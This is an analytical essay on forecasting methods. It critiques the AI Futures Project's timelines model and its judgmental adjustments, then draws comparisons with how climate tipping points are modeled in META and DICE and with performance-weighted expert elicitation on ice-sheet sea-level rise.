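Lifland partly justifies forecasting later dates than the model by pointing to an earlier time he did so. The later of the two versions of the timelines model published with *AI 2027* gave a median of December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be flawed or missing something and other forecasting methods also pointed to later dates. When the group rebuilt the model, it gave December 2031 with his median settings, and he concluded that his instinct had been sound.

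By that standard, his correction was in the right direction but about half as large as it should have been. The standard is weak, though, because it compares one of the team's forecasts with a later model by the same team. No superhuman coder had arrived, so the forecast could not be checked against the actual date.

The rebuild shows more about what was wrong with the old model. The AI Futures Project compared the new model with the old model's other version, which extended the time-horizon trend and, on median settings, forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027. It broke down the five-year difference between the two forecasts as follows.

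| Change in the rebuilt model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for growth in time horizons | About 1 year |
| Less speedup from AI before the superhuman coder | About 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments' need for compute, previously absent | About 1 year |

The two-year entry comes partly from a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, AI that doubled the pace of software research would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. But if ideas get harder to find, faster research uses up the easier ones sooner, and the growth rate falls back. The team had not realized it was assuming otherwise. The old model also overestimated the effect of AI systems partway to the superhuman coder, and half of that error came from a programming bug.

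The "unknown mistakes" that Lifland had allowed for in 2025 did exist, but his allowance didn't indicate what they were. About three of the five years come from the model's structure or errors in it. The other two come from revised numbers, which the model could in principle have covered with wider ranges.

### The objection that intuition goes in twice

A computational physicist who worked through the code of the *AI 2027* timelines model in mid-2025 found a different problem. In one variant, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the last, starting from 4.5 months. The doubling times form a geometric series, and their sum is finite:

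4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. An AI that could only do tasks lasting a few nanoseconds would become a superhuman coder by the same date as one that could already do 15-minute tasks. The forecasters assigned this curve a probability of roughly 40 percent, and they originally treated the 10 percent figure as certain. As a result, much of the forecast depended on the choice of curve and hardly at all on METR's measurement of current ability.

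The critic also objected to how the forecasters set some inputs. For one benchmark of AI research tasks, they had fitted a curve to past scores and then used their own judgment of when AI would reach the top score. In reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several errors, paid the critic a $500 bounty and dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. But they kept intuitive adjustment, which Lifland said he strongly favored when estimating parameters. He argued that no model could include all the important factors and also have data behind each of them. He and Kokotajlo thought a flawed model was still worth publishing if it was the least bad one available, because publishing it opened their reasoning to this kind of criticism.

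That is a fair defense of publishing, but it does less to answer other readers' worry that forecasters who choose both the curve and its settings by feel might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland granted that he had probably tuned some settings toward his existing beliefs unintentionally, and that the model's many adjustable numbers were a reason to distrust it. The problem gets worse when the same person then corrects the output. If caution has already led Lifland to choose a slow setting, adding a further delay out of caution counts the same caution twice.

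The model has changed its builders' own forecasts, which is some evidence that it does more than reproduce their intuitions. Results from the first version moved Kokotajlo's median for general AI from 2027 to 2028, and intermediate results from the new version moved Lifland's from 2033 to 2035.

### The forecasts of 2026

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. The dates moved earlier because METR had revised its tests and new systems had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Lifland cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Kokotajlo cut his to 4. Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the horizon the Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's new model, Claude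 Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

Lifland's corrected date was now earlier than his uncorrected date from three months before. The new evidence concerned the speed of a trend that the model already included, whereas he had added the correction for missing processes and hidden errors, so the change doesn't mean the correction was a mistake. But the episode shows that ordinary news can move these forecasts by much more than the correction's year and a half.

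Both forecasters ended up close to where they had started. In April 2025, Lifland's corrected median for a superhuman coder was 2030 and Kokotajlo's was 2028. A year later, their medians for the slightly easier Automated Coder were mid-2030 and mid-2028. Over the same period, the model's date for a superhuman coder, on Lifland's settings, moved from December 2028 to December 2031 before the faster trend moved the forecasts earlier again. Lifland's judgment was steadier than the model, which counts slightly in favor of his judgment, though a steady forecast can still be wrong.

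The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (summer 2026), moved the forecast dates slightly earlier again and made the model less dependent on time horizons. It added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters trust most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

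A simple version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, meaning that programmers work twice as fast with AI as without it. He assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 then takes uplift minus one about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The starting value is very uncertain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR experiment that probably understated the effect, as roughly the lowest plausible figure, and a survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4. With his other two numbers unchanged, starting at 1.04 gives 44 months and starting at 4 gives 13 months.

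All three methods produced similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because the same people chose the inputs each time. Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland's view when setting his doubling time, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters.

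Lifland repeated, almost word for word, his two reasons for expecting the Automated Coder later than the model does. Kokotajlo nearly dropped his adjustment, moving the model's date only one month earlier. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 percent. The forecasters' medians for expert-level AI had not moved closer together, even as the dates approached. Lifland called this somewhat concerning in the discussion below the update.

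The summer update also added a delay that the earlier version had ignored. A company benefits from a better training method only after it has trained a new system using that method, which takes time. Including this delay made takeoff somewhat slower. In December Lifland had judged that the known omissions, taken together, made the model's takeoff too slow, and he may still be right about the total. But this omission had made it too fast, so the direction of the combined error is little guide to the effect of the next missing process someone finds.

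### Delays that the trend already contains

Lifland's allowance for data may count some delay twice, because METR's trend already reflects the usual data shortages. Suppose that horizons would double every three months with unlimited data, but shortages stretch this to the four months shown in METR's graph. If a forecaster then lengthens the doubling time by another third to account for the same shortages, it becomes 5.3 months. Over ten doublings, this mistake adds 13 months to the forecast.

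Data may well become scarcer, relative to need, than it was during the period METR measured, which would justify some further delay. Longer tasks are more expensive to build and grade, and there are fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from than of hour-long ones. But Lifland has said that he accounts for the difficulty of creating long tasks partly through his adjustment for data and partly through the setting that controls how much easier each doubling gets. Unless he has kept the two shares separate, he could be counting some of the same delay twice.

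Halstead considered whether AI systems' poor judgment and unreliable motives might delay the Automated Coder. He reasoned that their effect should "already be priced into the uplift trend", because these failings already reduce how much AI helps programmers. But he added that if good judgment is a necessary complement to technical skill and improves more slowly, it will increasingly limit uplift, which will fall below its past trend.

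The same error can also make a forecast too early. Until the summer update, the model's calibration treated current progress as if people had made it without AI. The observed trend already included some help from AI, and the model added that help again when it projected the trend forward, so its forecast date for the Automated Coder was too early. The error from this approximation was small when AI barely helped researchers and grew as AI became more useful.

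### Compared with the DICE allowance

Barrage and Nordhaus quantify each of their additions separately. Lifland published a supplement listing the adjustments he considered, and his main reasons are easy to find. But in the summary that most people read, a single delay of about a year and a half covers both unknown errors and data. A critic with a good study of data supply couldn't tell from the summary how much of that delay to remove.

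Halstead's treatment of takeoff is easier to reuse because he wrote it as a rule that anyone can apply to the model's output. To account for AI's effect on chip production, he gave each simulation a maximum takeoff length, chosen with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. To account for research steps that can't run in parallel, he gave each simulation a 25 percent chance of a minimum length of six months. The rule halves the chance of a takeoff longer than five years, because only two of the four limits allow one. Halstead had written that chip automation would make such takeoffs "quite unlikely", so if the model originally gave them a high probability, his rule may be too mild. His limits are still guesses, but other people can dispute each one separately.

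The forecasters had not settled at first on what they were predicting. Their supplementary material implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other nontechnical delays, but some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. Since the summer update, all the forecasts describe progress as fast as is technically feasible. They should therefore no longer include an allowance for regulation, and anyone who wants to predict what will actually happen has to add one.

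The AI Futures Project bases the size of one adjustment on its past errors. The team compared events with the predictions in *AI 2027* and found that reality was moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and how it combined them. At 75 percent, the 21 months that the scenario allowed from its publication to the Automated Coder become 28, which moves that milestone to mid 2027. At 60 percent they become 35, which moves it to early 2028. Public attention to AI was the scenario's worst miss, and one of the forecasters later conceded that it perhaps should not count toward a forecast of capabilities. Stretching the schedule also assumes that events will follow the scenario's order and that only their speed will differ.

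AI forecasters have an advantage over Barrage and Nordhaus, who may never learn whether their judgmental allowance of 0.5 percent was right. Halstead's correction can be tested in January 2030. A standard measure is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If an Automated Coder exists by then, Halstead's 60 percent will score 0.16 and the model's 70 percent will score 0.09. If none exists, Halstead will score 0.36 and the model 0.49. The correction improves the expected score if the true chance is below 65 percent.

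One milestone is too little to judge a forecaster by, and the result will come too late to help anyone prepare. Forecasters could test their corrections sooner by translating them into quantities they can observe every few months. For example, a forecaster who expects data shortages to cause a one-year delay could state when the growth of time horizons should slow, and by how much.

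## Eight climate tipping points combined in one model

A modeler who can name a missing process, such as Lifland's data shortage, can give it its own equations instead of an allowance. Climate economists have done this for tipping points since the 1990s, usually one or two at a time. *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021) combines eight of them in one model and is the source of the 1 percent entry for tipping points in DICE-2023.

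### From 52 papers to 21

Dietz and his co-authors found 52 papers that modeled the economic effects of at least one tipping point. Many contained hardly any physics. For example, one made the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide jump instantly, another cut world output by an arbitrary amount, and a third permanently lowered human welfare in a single step. The team kept the 21 papers that modeled the physics behind the tipping point in at least a simplified form.

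These papers' results were too different to average the way a medical meta-analysis averages trials of the same drug. The papers studied different tipping points and used different IAMs, emissions and discount rates. Some reported the harm from one extra ton of carbon dioxide, and others reported the total harm. An average would also have missed any effect of one tipping point on another.

The team therefore rebuilt the tipping-point equations as modules and put them into a single new IAM, later named META. They kept the original equations and numbers, adding to them only where necessary, such as to turn a "what if" scenario into an event with a probability. The modules determined much of what META had to contain. Thawing permafrost releases methane, so META tracks methane separately from carbon dioxide. Melting ice sheets raise sea level, so it includes an equation for sea level. Changes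 in ocean currents affect countries differently, so it calculates damage country by country.

### Gradual processes and sudden events

Some modules describe a process that has no single moment of tipping. In the permafrost module, warming thaws frozen ground, which releases carbon dioxide and methane, and these gases cause more warming. Modelers can set each step using research on that step.

Other modules use a hazard rate, which is the chance that an event will happen in a given year if it hasn't happened already. The Amazon module comes from Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (2016). They give the yearly chance that the rainforest starts to die back as

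p = 1 − exp(−b · max(0, T − 1))

where T is warming in °C since preindustrial times and b is 0.00163 for the Amazon. The chance is zero up to 1 °C of warming, 0.16 percent a year at 2 °C and 0.33 percent at 3 °C. These small chances add up, so a century at 2 °C gives a 15 percent chance of dieback and a century at 3 °C gives 28 percent. Once dieback starts, it is irreversible and releases 50 billion tons of carbon over 50 years.

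Cai and colleagues chose b to match an earlier survey of climate scientists. For a world that warms by 2.5 °C by 2100 and 3 °C by 2200, the scientists, on average, gave the Amazon a 48 percent chance of tipping by 2200, the Greenland ice sheet 52 percent, and the Atlantic overturning circulation 22 percent.

A hazard rate lets a modeler include a threshold without knowing exactly where it is. Each simulated future can contain a sudden change, but its timing varies, so the average of thousands of futures is a smooth curve. A sudden event can also have slow effects. In META, the West Antarctic ice sheet starts to disintegrate at a particular moment, but the sea then rises gradually.

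### What the eight add to the social cost of carbon

Dietz and his co-authors ran META 10,000 times, drawing uncertain parameters at random each time. The expected social cost of carbon, which is the average over the runs, was $52.03 a ton without tipping points and $64.80 with all eight, an increase of 24.5 percent.

| Tipping point | Type of module | Change in expected social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|
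| Release of methane frozen in the seabed | Event | +13.1% |
| Permafrost thaw | Process | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | Event | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | Process | +1.8% |
| Indian summer monsoon | Process | +1.3% |
| Amazon dieback | Event | +0.1% |
| Slowdown of the Atlantic circulation | Event | −1.4% |
| Loss of reflective sea ice and snow | Process | −1.7% |
| All eight together | | +24.5% |

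Seabed methane accounts for more than half of the total and is perhaps the least certain module. Under other published assumptions about how much methane escapes, the increase ranges from 4.1 to 49.2 percent. The Amazon adds almost nothing because its module counts only the harm from the released carbon, which equals about five years of current emissions from fossil fuels and industry. The module omits lost species and other damage from the loss of the forest.

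Two of the tipping points lower the social cost of carbon. The first is a slowdown of the Atlantic circulation, which then carries less heat north and spares some countries, especially the large economies of northwestern Europe, part of the warming that would have harmed them. The second is the loss of ice and snow, which adds to warming because they reflect sunlight. The usual figure for climate sensitivity already includes this effect at a constant strength, but the effect weakens as less ice remains to be lost. The module corrects for this, which raises projected temperatures at first but lowers them in the long run.

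The eight separate effects also sum to 24.5 percent, because the interactions between the tipping points cancel out. The six harmful tipping points add 27.6 percent when run separately and 28.9 percent when run together, so they make one another slightly worse. The two beneficial ones subtract 3.1 points when run separately and 4.4 points when added to the other six. META omits 12 of the 56 possible links between pairs of tipping points, so the exact cancellation is partly luck.

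A few extreme runs pull up the average. Tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by 18.8 percent in the median run and by no more than 22.5 percent in three quarters of the runs, but by more than 132 percent in the most extreme 0.5 percent. When the team also varied emissions, discounting and the form of the damage, the average increase was 42.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval from −0.3 to +186 percent. The social cost of carbon at least doubled in about a tenth of these runs.

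### The dispute over 1.4 percent

Dietz and his co-authors also expressed their result as a damage curve that other modelers could use. In it, tipping points reduce world consumption per person by about 1 percent at 3 °C of warming and 1.4 percent at 6 °C. Keen, Lenton and colleagues objected in a 2022 letter, *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*, that the 1.4 percent figure failed a "smell test". The Earth was last 6 °C warmer about 40 million years ago, and they found it inconceivable that passing every tipping point would cost so little. They also objected to the study behind the Atlantic module, which found that losing the circulation would increase world output, whereas other researchers expected a catastrophic fall in food production.

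Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Keen et al*, pointed out that 1.4 percent is only the extra damage from tipping points, on top of much larger damage from warming itself. Most of Keen et al.'s letter criticized an equation that the main results do not use, which covers harm to things without a market price, such as health and ecosystems. But Dietz and colleagues agreed that their numbers were "probable underestimates", as their original abstract had said, because the literature did not yet cover some tipping points, some links between them and some kinds of harm. They added that the damage would be far larger if warming permanently slowed economic growth, though the latest evidence did not support the most extreme version of that assumption.

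The reply corrects a misunderstanding, but 1.4 percent is still hard to believe because it implies that going from 3 to 6 °C adds only 0.4 percentage points to the damage from tipping points. The figure is low partly because most of the modules add to damage only through changes in temperature or sea level. If nobody has modeled how losing the Amazon would affect rainfall on nearby farms, META can't include that effect. Gernot Wagner, a co-author, told Inside Climate News that just a couple of tipping points that amplify each other could double or triple the estimates.

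### New work on the Atlantic module

META's code is public, so other researchers could work on the Atlantic module directly. In *Weakening AMOC reduces ocean carbon uptake and increases the social cost*, Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo (2025) added one of the missing harms. The Atlantic circulation carries carbon-rich surface water into the deep ocean, so when it weakens, more carbon dioxide stays in the air. They simulated this in a detailed climate model, found that carbon uptake falls roughly in proportion to the weakening, and used this relationship to build a new META module.

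In the projections, the ocean holds 3.9 to 12.4 billion tons less carbon by 2100 than it otherwise would. Fossil fuels currently emit about 10 billion tons of carbon a year. The reduced uptake raises the social cost of carbon by 0.5 to 1.63 percent, about as much as the cooling effect lowers it. Adding this one neglected effect therefore makes it unclear whether the Atlantic's overall contribution raises or lowers the social cost of carbon.

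Hansen, Alastrué de Asenjo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of AMOC-induced temperature patterns on the global social cost*, found that META counts some of the weakening of the circulation twice, because the climate projections it uses for each country's future temperature already include some weakening. After correcting for this, they still found that the temperature effects of the weakening lower the social cost of carbon, but only because the world as a whole becomes cooler. The distribution of the temperature changes among countries raises the social cost, contrary to what earlier studies had assumed.

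The hazard rate may also have the wrong form. According to *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026), existing estimates put the threshold for AMOC collapse at 4 °C, with a range from 1.4 to 8.0 °C, but many results indicate that the speed of the change matters too. A hazard rate that depends only on temperature gives the same yearly chance of collapse at 2 °C whether the world took 50 years or 500 to warm that much.

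### From lower bound to central estimate

Barrage and Nordhaus used the 1 percent figure for 3 °C in their central damage estimate, but not the rest of the curve. On DICE's quadratic curve, tipping damage reaches 4 percent at 6 °C, nearly three times the original study's figure. For a fixed path of emissions and output, the tipping entry also raises DICE's social cost of carbon by 47 percent above what the other two damage entries would give (1.0 divided by 2.12), compared with 24.5 percent in META. These percentages are not strictly comparable because the two models have different baselines, but a result's influence can clearly change when a modeler moves it into another model.

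The entry at 3 °C is probably still an underestimate, but it is now part of a best estimate. The 0.5 percent judgmental allowance has to cover the tipping points that META lacks, such as dieback of the northern forests and changes in the West African monsoon. The one-in-ten chance that tipping points double the social cost of carbon is lost, because a single coefficient can't represent a range of outcomes.

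### A planner who can act before the threshold

Emissions in META follow a fixed scenario. In Cai, Lenton and Lontzek's earlier version of DICE with five tipping events, a planner chooses how far to cut emissions each year, knowing the hazard rates but not when the events will happen. Their social cost of carbon rose from $15 to $116, but only part of that rise came from tipping points.

The rest came from a change in the planner's preferences. DICE uses one number for both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Cai and colleagues separated the two, using values consistent with financial-market data, which alone raised the social cost of carbon from $15 to $36. Adding the tipping points raised it to $116. With DICE's original preferences, the tipping points raised it only from $15 to $28.

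The planner in this model spends heavily on cutting emissions, which reduces the chance of at least one tipping event by 2100 from 46 to 11 percent. The social cost of carbon falls after most events, because they no longer need preventing. But it jumps when the Greenland ice sheet tips, because the meltwater makes a collapse of the Atlantic circulation more likely. On average, interactions between tipping points add only $7 to the social cost of carbon, but in any single future it depends heavily on the order of events.

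The two studies disagree most about the Atlantic circulation. In META its slowdown is a small benefit, while Cai and colleagues assume that its collapse eventually reduces world output by 15 percent. They chose a figure below Nordhaus's 25 to 30 percent because adding the damages from the other four events could otherwise make the total too high. They call the final damages for all five events the "most problematic and debatable" of their settings, and varying them along with the speed of each event gives a social cost of carbon from $50 to $166. Their hazard rates came from a survey of experts, but the damages were mostly their own judgment, so a critic of the 0.5 percent in DICE could make much the same complaint about them.

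### A chip-supply shock in a takeoff forecast

A takeoff model could use both kinds of module. A process equation suits a shortage of training data that gradually worsens, and a hazard rate suits a war or embargo that suddenly cuts off advanced chips. Neither suits the threshold for a software intelligence explosion, which depends on the model's parameter values and not on an event that might happen in a given year.

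Here is an invented example. Suppose that a model gives a 30 percent chance of a takeoff lasting two years, a 40 percent chance of four years and a 30 percent chance of eight, for a mean of 4.6 years. The forecaster adds a 5 percent chance each year of a chip-supply shock that delays the end of the takeoff by three years, and assumes that it can happen only once. The chance of a shock during a takeoff that would otherwise last n years is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 10 percent for two years, 19 percent for four and 34 percent for eight. The average delay is

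3 × (0.3 × 0.098 + 0.4 × 0.185 + 0.3 × 0.337) = 0.6 years

| Yearly chance of a shock | Mean length | Median length | Chance of more than ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 years | 4 years | 0% |
| 1% | 4.7 years | 4 years | 2% |
| 5% | 5.2 years | 4 years | 10% |
| 10% | 5.7 years | 4 years | 17% |

At 5 percent, the shock adds about seven months to the mean and leaves the median unchanged, but it raises the chance of a takeoff longer than ten years from zero to 10 percent. Adding the same delay to every outcome would give the same mean but miss this change. Most of the extra delay falls on takeoffs that were already slow, because they are exposed to the hazard for longer. The shock makes fast takeoffs only slightly less likely, lowering the chance of a two-year takeoff from 30 to 27 percent.

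The forecaster should therefore report the tails as well as the mean. *The risk of climate ruin* (Bettis, Dietz and Silver, 2016) explains that insurers already consider both. They base premiums on average losses but hold enough capital to survive an extremely bad year, which British regulators define as one with a 1 in 200 chance. *Global methane action pays for itself at least six times over* (Stoerk, Rising and colleagues) reports both the mean and the tail of META's results. In the paper's central scenario, cutting methane reduces average climate damage in 2050 from 3.5 to 3.1 percent of world consumption, and damage at the 95th percentile from 6.4 to 5.9 percent.

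A simulation like this is enough for forecasting dates, but a model for choosing policy also needs a planner who is uncertain about the future. A government deciding how many chips to stockpile, for example, has to choose before it knows whether there will be a shock. A common shortcut is to solve a model many times, each time as if the future were known, and then average the answers. Cai (2020), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, warns that this can give very biased results.

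The arithmetic is easy to transfer from climate to AI, but the evidence for the hazard rate is not. Climate scientists can study how ice sheets melt and can add fresh water to a simulated Atlantic to see how the currents respond. They also have records of past abrupt changes. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (2026) describes repeated rapid climate shifts found in ice cores and marine sediments, including the Younger Dryas cold period. Some past changes linked to the Atlantic circulation took a decade or less. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Lenton and co-authors, 2022) drew on such records, as well as recent observations, early warning signals, model projections and theory, to reassess the thresholds. Even with this evidence, the range for the Atlantic threshold is more than 6 °C wide.

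AI forecasters have no earlier takeoff to study, and the history of chip production is short. Suppose that 30 years of records contain no shock as large as the one in the example. A 1 percent annual hazard would produce such a record 74 percent of the time and a 5 percent hazard 21 percent of the time, so the record favors the lower figure by only about 3.4 to 1. The record is also of little use for predicting the future if the hazard changes. An embargo may become more likely as AI becomes more valuable to governments, much as tipping becomes more likely with warming, but forecasters have no past cases from which to estimate how fast the risk would grow. They can still publish the module and let readers set the hazard themselves. A reader with good reasons to set it at 1 percent instead of 5 percent would then see the chance of a takeoff longer than ten years fall from 10 percent to 2 percent.

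## An ice-sheet panel that weighted experts by tested accuracy

When modelers can't get a number from a model or the historical record, they can ask experts. Cai and colleagues did this for their hazard rates, which they matched to climate scientists' average answers. An average counts every answer equally, although some experts are much better than others at judging how uncertain they should be. Structured expert judgment is a procedure for eliciting experts' probability ranges and combining them by stated rules. One version tests the experts first, and a 2019 study used it to estimate how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will raise sea level.

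### What the ice-sheet models could not supply

People who plan sea walls need to know the most likely sea level and how high the sea might plausibly rise. The ice sheets are the largest source of uncertainty in such estimates, according to *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019). An ice sheet gains mass from snowfall and loses it when meltwater runs off the surface or glaciers discharge ice into the ocean. Discharge is especially hard to model. It depends on how slippery the rock under the ice is and on floating ice shelves that hold the glaciers back. It could also speed up greatly if tall ice cliffs start to collapse, a process glaciologists call marine ice cliff instability.

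The satellite record of the ice sheets covered only about 25 years, too short a time to separate a lasting trend from natural variation. Of the 22 experts in the study, seven thought West Antarctica's recent ice loss came largely from natural variation, seven put more weight on outside causes such as human-made warming, and eight weighted the two equally.

The IPCC's 2007 projections left out rapid changes in ice flow (de Vries and van de Wal, 2015, *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*). Its 2013 report included them but gave only a "likely" range, which Bamber and colleagues treat as the 17th to 83rd percentile, so planners who wanted the 95th percentile had no figure to use.

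Bamber and colleagues held two workshops in early 2018, with 13 experts in Washington and nine near London. The experts estimated 72 quantities, covering snowfall, runoff and discharge for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica at four dates between 2050 and 2300, in two futures where warming levels off in 2100 at 2 °C or at 5 °C. The organizers specified temperatures instead of emissions so that an expert's view of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide would not affect the answers about ice. The experts discussed the questions together but answered them privately, which took six to eight hours. On the second day they saw provisional results and could revise their answers, but few did.

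### How the classical model sets the weights

Roger Cooke, a mathematician and co-author of the study, developed its weighting method in the 1980s. He calls it the classical model because it resembles classical hypothesis testing. It treats each expert as a hypothesis and checks how well the data fit.

Experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each quantity. These divide the possible answers into four bands, to which the expert assigns probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. The experts also give these percentiles for seed questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the organizers know or will soon know. For example, experts on an earlier ice-sheet panel estimated how much mass Iceland's main ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–10. The 2018 panel answered 16 seed questions.

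The calibration score measures whether the true answers fall into the four bands about as often as they should. If n is the number of seed questions, sᵢ the share of true answers that fall in band i and pᵢ the probability of that band, the mismatch is

D = 2n · Σ sᵢ · ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The score is the p-value of D, which is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. The chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom gives its approximate value. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

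An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, which would be of little use to a planner. The information score therefore rewards narrow ones. For a single question it is

Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the fraction of the whole interval of possible answers that band i covers. The interval is just wide enough to include every expert's percentiles and the true answer, plus a margin of 10 percent at each end. The expert's score is the average over all the seed questions.

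An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, but is zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Bamber and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.01.

This invented example has two experts and ten seed questions. For simplicity, the possible answers to every question run from 0 to 100, and each expert gives the same three percentiles every time. Expert A gives wide ranges, and expert B's are a third as wide.

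| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in each band | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Mismatch D | 0.89 | 6.22 |
| Calibration score | 0.828 | 0.101 |
| Information score | 0.226 | 1.146 |
| Product | 0.187 | 0.116 |
| Weight | 62% | 38% |

Expert B's 90 percent ranges missed four answers out of ten, whereas a calibrated expert's would miss about one. B still gets 38 percent of the weight, because four misses in ten could be bad luck and the ranges were informative. If B had missed six, with three answers above the ranges and three below, the calibration score would have been 0.002 and the weight zero.

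The panel's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If expert A gives a 10 percent chance that sea level will rise by more than a meter and expert B gives a 2 percent chance, the panel's forecast is 7 percent.

Information scores affected the weights less in the real panel than in this example, because the experts' calibration scores varied over seven orders of magnitude while their information scores differed by no more than a factor of three. The cutoff also discourages experts from misstating their beliefs, because with a cutoff, they get the highest expected weight in the long run by stating what they truly believe. The theory requires a cutoff but does not determine its value.

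### A sea-level rise of more than two meters

Eight of the 22 experts passed the cutoff, six from the Washington workshop and two from London. The table gives their combined estimates for 2100, measured from 2000. The totals also include contributions from mountain glaciers, water stored on land and the expansion of warming seawater, which Bamber and colleagues took from an existing set of projections.

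| Rise by 2100 | 2 °C of warming | 5 °C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets, median | 26 cm | 51 cm |
| Ice sheets, 5th to 95th percentile | 3 to 81 cm | 7 to 178 cm |
| Total, median | 69 cm | 111 cm |
| Total, 5th to 95th percentile | 36 to 126 cm | 62 to 238 cm |

At 5 °C, the 95th percentile for the total is more than twice the upper value in the IPCC's 2013 report. The range extends 127 cm above the median but only 49 cm below it.

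Very high sea-level rise has different causes from moderate rise. At 5 °C of warming, Greenland supplies about half of the average ice-sheet contribution. In the most extreme tenth of outcomes, it supplies less than a third, and West Antarctica supplies about half. A flat markup on the median, like the 25 percent markup formerly used in DICE, would not have captured this shift.

The experts also judged whether extremes would coincide. For example, the organizers asked how likely Greenland's runoff was to exceed its 95th percentile if its discharge exceeded its own 95th percentile. If the two were independent, the answer would be 5 percent. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) translates the experts' verbal answers into numbers and puts a "strong positive" link at 80 percent.

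Bamber and colleagues report that including these links raised their estimates by roughly 15 percent. The increase is in the upper tail. In a reanalysis by Kurowicka and colleagues, the links left the average ice-sheet contribution for 5 °C of warming in 2100 almost unchanged and lowered the median from 48 to 44 cm, but raised the 95th percentile from 148 to 165 cm. The chance that the ice sheets alone would add more than two meters rose from 1 percent to nearly 5 percent.

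The weights had an effect of similar size. Without the links, the 95th percentile was 173 cm with equal weights and 148 cm with performance weights, while the medians were almost the same. Weighting mattered far more in a pilot exercise with nine experts from the earlier panel, where it cut the 95th percentile for 3 °C of warming from 112 to 72 cm and gave only two of the nine any weight.

The 2018 panel also relied heavily on two experts, who held 28 and 30 percent of the weight. For 5 °C of warming, one expected the ice sheets to add an average of 79 cm to sea level by 2100, and the other expected 43 cm. Both had passed a demanding test, but their results could not show which of them was right about 2100.

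### The dispute over the earlier panel

Bamber and Aspinall had run a similar panel of 13 experts in 2012. Its 95th percentile for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise between 2010 and 2100 was 84 cm. De Vries and van de Wal objected that this figure hid how much the experts disagreed. For both East and West Antarctica, the weighted high-end estimates were close to the highest individual answers, because a few experts with very high estimates also had high weights.

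They also found that the result depended on choices the experts had not made. Three percentiles don't determine a whole distribution, so Bamber and Aspinall had fitted a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail. That curve needs a lowest possible value, which nobody had asked the experts for. When de Vries and van de Wal chose the minimum that made the curve pass exactly through all three percentiles, the 84 cm estimate rose to 117 cm. With a lower minimum, it fell to 70 cm.

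Their own method weighted all the experts equally. It produced a high-end estimate of 53 cm, with a range of 38 to 77 cm that reflects the experts' disagreement.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, replied that the critics had misunderstood the weights, which came from the seed questions and not from the experts' ratings of themselves. They also argued that the critics' method amounts to averaging the experts' percentiles. If one expert's 90 percent range is 0 to 10 cm and another's is 90 to 100 cm, averaging their percentiles gives a range of 45 to 55 cm, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities keeps both possibilities. When Bamber and his colleagues tested percentile averaging on 33 expert panels, its calibration score fell below 0.05 in 18 of them.

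This is a strong argument against using 53 cm as the panel's 95th percentile. It is weaker against the original complaint, because the critics had published the 38 to 77 cm range to show the disagreement. The reply accepts that other curves were possible and leaves the effect of the choice of curve for later.

By 2018 the team had stopped using lognormal curves and instead spread each expert's probability evenly within each band. This avoids inventing a long tail, but the top 5 percent now ends at a limit just above the highest answer any expert gave. The 95th percentile comes fairly directly from the experts, but anything much beyond it depends heavily on this rule.

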